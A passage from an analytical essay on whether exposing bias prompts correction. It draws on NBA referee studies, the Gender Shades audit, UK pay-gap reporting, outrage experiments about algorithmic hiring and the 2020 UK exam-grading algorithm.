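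The league doesn't seem to have forced the change. The referees who left after 2007 had been no more biased than those who stayed, the league did not start mixing its crews more, and its officials said they had never discussed the study with the referees. Pope and colleagues concluded that the referees had probably corrected themselves. The published version of *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* more cautiously allows that players may have adjusted their behaviour or that referees may have felt institutional pressure.

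Hiring managers would find it harder than NBA referees did to correct their own bias, because few managers ever see a tally of whom they rejected, while anyone can count a referee's calls. The NBA also gained nothing from the referees' bias, so nobody had to give up profit to correct it.

### Companies named in an audit

In 2017 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for guessing whether a face belongs to a man or a woman, in an audit known as Gender Shades. They sent the companies the results that December and published them with the companies' names in February 2018. In August 2018 researchers repeated the test and added two companies. The table shows the difference in error rates, in percentage points, between the group each program handled worst and the one it handled best.

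| Company | In the first audit? | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

Being named in the audit may have led companies to improve, but nobody tested Kairos or Amazon in 2017, so these two unnamed companies may have been improving too. The stronger evidence that publicity mattered is that all three named companies released new versions within about seven months, and IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they did.

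The repair also cut the three programs' overall error rates by 6 to 8 percentage points, mostly because they made far fewer mistakes on darker-skinned women. A developer choosing between rival programs would want that improvement whether or not it cared about fairness. As with the referees, the audit had found a mistake that the companies had good commercial reasons to fix.

Some of the improvements were smaller than they first appeared. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, while the second test found 17 percent, because IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99 percent. To improve its data, IBM also collected photographs from Flickr without the consent of the people in them. Reducing bias in one task also doesn't remove it from another. When a US government institute later tested programs that check whether two photographs show the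 same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, depending on the program. Similarly, a vendor could change its hiring software to pass a test for bias based on names while the software still penalises career gaps.

### Published pay gaps

British pay reporting is closer to hiring because it applies to employers. Since 2018, firms in Great Britain with at least 250 employees have had to publish the difference between men's and women's hourly pay on their own websites and a government one. Before the law, only a third of firms in one survey had calculated this figure, and 3 percent had published it. The law doesn't penalise firms for a large gap, but they can face an unlimited fine if they publish nothing. All the firms the law covered eventually complied.

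Blundell, Duchini and colleagues (2024), in *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality*, compared firms just above the 250-employee threshold with firms just below it, before and after the law. They grouped firms by their size in 2015, so that a firm couldn't affect the comparison by shrinking to avoid the law. Among people who stayed with the same employer, the law narrowed the gender pay gap by 3 percentage points, or about 19 percent of the initial 16-point gap.

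Women's pay didn't rise. Nobody's pay was cut, but men's pay ended up 2.9 percent lower than it would have been, because they received smaller bonuses and, for a time, fewer promotions. The firms had narrowed the gap in a way that saved them money at their male employees' expense. Someone who objects to the gap because women are underpaid will think less of this result than someone who objects to the inequality itself.

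The effect on a firm's whole workforce is less clear. When Blundell and colleagues also counted people who joined or left, the narrowing of the pay gap became smaller and was no longer statistically significant. The typical firm's published median gap has stayed at 12 or 13 percent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of Mandatory Gender Pay Gap Disclosure in the UK* (2021) describes another study, in which gaps narrowed between the first and second years only at firms with 250 to 499 employees.

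A firm can also improve its pay gap figure without treating anyone better. Suppose it employs ten men at £20 an hour, five women at £20 and five women at £10. The women average £15, which is 25 percent less than the men. If three of the low-paid women leave, the gap falls to 14 percent. Kemeny, Nathan and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I go?*, found signs that something like this happened. Women at firms covered by the law became 1.4 percentage points more likely to leave than men, and those who left tended to be low-paid and to move into worse-paid occupations. The paper is a preliminary draft, and in a version from the month before, they gave a different description of the women who left. Blundell and colleagues also saw more women leaving, but the result didn't hold in all their checks.

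The selection ratio has the same weakness. The firm that hired 20 of 100 men and 6 of 50 women could have raised its ratio from 0.6 to 0.86 without changing whom it hired, by discouraging 15 of the unsuccessful women from applying.

Publicity itself probably made some difference. Firms with larger published gaps had worse reputations among women and employees in surveys, and firms that had spent more on advertising before the law seemed to narrow their gaps more. Given a choice between hypothetical jobs, over half of women would take 2.5 percent less pay to avoid an employer with a large gap. In Austria, where firms must produce similar reports only for internal use, Gulyas, Seitz and Sinha (2021) found no effect on pay and could rule out a narrowing of more than 0.4 points. Denmark's reports are also internal, but researchers found that men's pay grew more slowly there.

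### Less anger at a program

If public pressure is what makes firms change, it matters whether people get as angry at a program as at a manager. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told 770 Americans about an invented technology company that hired almost no women because the first stage of its screening gave them low ratings. Some read that a personnel specialist had given the ratings, and others that a self-learning program had. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage averaged 73 among those who read about the specialist and 61 among those who read about the program.

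The researchers started with 240 people, found no significant difference and then enlarged the sample, so the result calls for some caution. But five similar experiments, covering race and age as well as sex, gave the same result. People seem to have been less outraged by the program because they thought it less prejudiced than a human. When they read that its programmers worked for a company known for treating women badly, they were as outraged at the program as at a human. Among workers at Norwegian technology firms, those who said they knew more about AI were less outraged by the program.

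Using a program didn't clearly spare the company blame. In one experiment, people were about equally outraged at the company whether a program or a person had done the screening, partly because they had disliked its use of a program from the start. In another, people judged a company slightly less harshly if a program rather than a person had discriminated, and gave it less credit if a program had favoured women. People were also less likely to hold the company legally liable for a program's discrimination. That could matter in a disparate impact case, where the law doesn't require a prejudiced motive but a juror might still look for one.

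Even the basic finding is in some doubt. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 people that found the opposite about motives. One researcher worked on both projects, so the disagreement isn't between rival research groups. Public opinion about hiring software may not have settled yet.

### Disparities that people take as evidence

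Exposure can also make people less willing to change a policy. Hetey and Eberhardt (2014), in *Racial Disparities in Incarceration*, showed 62 white voters at a train station near San Francisco a video of prisoners' photographs. Some voters saw a video in which 25 percent of the prisoners were black, and others saw one in which 45 percent were. The first figure roughly matched California's prisons as a whole, and the second matched the prisoners held under its "three strikes" law, which could impose a life sentence for a minor third offence. The experimenter then offered everyone a real petition to soften that law.

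Of the 29 voters who saw fewer black prisoners, 15 (52 percent) signed, compared with 9 of the 33 (27 percent) who saw more. Both groups thought the law too harsh. One more signature in the second group would have made the difference statistically insignificant.

A second experiment, with 164 white New Yorkers, gave stronger evidence. Participants read that either 40 or 60 percent of the state's prisoners were black, then said whether they would have signed a petition against police stopping and searching people on the street. A third of those who read the lower figure would have signed, compared with 12 percent of those who read the higher one. Hetey and Eberhardt attribute this partly to fear of crime. However, two of their four questions about fear asked how justified and how necessary the searches were, which is close to asking whether people supported the searches.

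These experiments are small and need repeating on a larger scale. *Structurally unjust* reports that, in other research, showing white Americans figures on a disparity without explaining how it arose either had no effect on their policy views or, in some cases, increased support for punishment.

The same could happen with a selection ratio. Someone who reads that a program passes 28 percent of women and 40 percent of men may conclude that the program is biased, or that the women were less qualified. A regulator that published only the ratio would leave readers to choose the explanation they already believed. It could also publish the source of the gap, such as the choice of first-year sales as the objective.

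### Anger at the calculation

People can also object to the calculation itself. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a transplant to save a boy's life or on the hospital's other needs. People thought badly of an administrator who chose the other needs. They also thought worse of one who saved the boy after long reflection than of one who saved him at once. When the choice was between two boys' lives, people thought better of an administrator who reflected for longer.

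The paper also covers accurate averages of the kind Phelps described. People accepted higher insurance premiums in neighbourhoods with a higher risk of fire, but many, especially liberals, objected if they learned that those neighbourhoods were mostly black.

A firm that calculates what the six swaps would cost may therefore anger people even if it then hires more fairly. It would be safer for the firm never to calculate the cost, or to describe it in terms other than money. The same loss could be described as "we would have to close a branch," which sounds like a choice between two groups of workers, or as "we would lose $360,000," which sounds like a price on fairness. But this evidence comes from reactions to short stories, and employers often talk about the cost of regulation without much outcry, so the anger may be weaker when the sacred value is a fair chance at a job rather than a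 child's life.

### The 2020 exam grades

The algorithm that set British school grades in 2020 relied mainly on each school's past results, and used teachers' rankings to decide which pupils got the top grades. Suppose two pupils in a class of 20 usually earned an A at a school, and this year the teachers predicted six As. The algorithm would give As to roughly the top two. The pupil ranked third would lose her predicted A because of earlier pupils' results, however good her own work had been.

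According to Brookings, the downgrading hit state schools in poor areas particularly hard, and some of the best pupils missed the grades they needed for university. After protests, the government switched to the teachers' predictions within days.

Replacing the algorithm's A-level grades with teachers' grades abandoned the aim of preventing grade inflation without fully achieving fair treatment for each pupil. The share of grades at A or above rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third in 2020. A pupil with a cautious teacher could now do worse than an equally good pupil with a generous one, and neither could find out. The conflict between the two aims remained, but it was harder to see because thousands of teachers were now making the judgments separately.

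In September 2021 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, announced that grades in 2022 would be set about halfway between the levels of 2021 and 2019, before returning to normal. This openly stated compromise on how much grade inflation to accept came only after a year and a public failure. Hirschman thought people could reach compromises of this kind when they can split the difference.

Pupils had advantages over job applicants. They had a teacher's prediction to compare their results with, and they all received those results on the same day, whereas rejected applicants hear at different times, if at all.

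### When exposure leads to correction

The corrections mostly followed when people knew whom to blame, the remedy was easy, and observers could penalise those responsible. Each of the about 60 regular referees could recognise himself in the newspaper coverage, even though it didn't single out individuals. The software companies' customers could switch to competitors, and voters could turn against the government. In the prison experiments, by contrast, nobody in particular was to blame for the disparity, and the people who saw it were not the ones it harmed.

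The cases are few, and researchers are more likely to study exposures that drew public attention. The conditions also overlap, because a firm with angry customers has more reason to pay for a costly remedy. Still, they allow a reasonable guess about hiring. The real estate company in the lawsuit would probably switch from first-year to two-year sales if a newspaper reported that the change would help women at almost no cost. A firm that would lose $360,000 by hiring more fairly might accept the bad publicity instead, particularly if few of its customers know its name.

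So far, employers have also been able to respond by revealing less. Amazon dropped its program quietly, and after the Workday ruling, lawyers advised companies to run bias tests under legal privilege. British firms couldn't do this because the law specified what they had to calculate and where to publish it. But the law let each firm choose its own remedy, and firms chose one that cost them nothing. If the only effective remedy is expensive, a government that wants firms to adopt it will probably have to require it or help pay for it.
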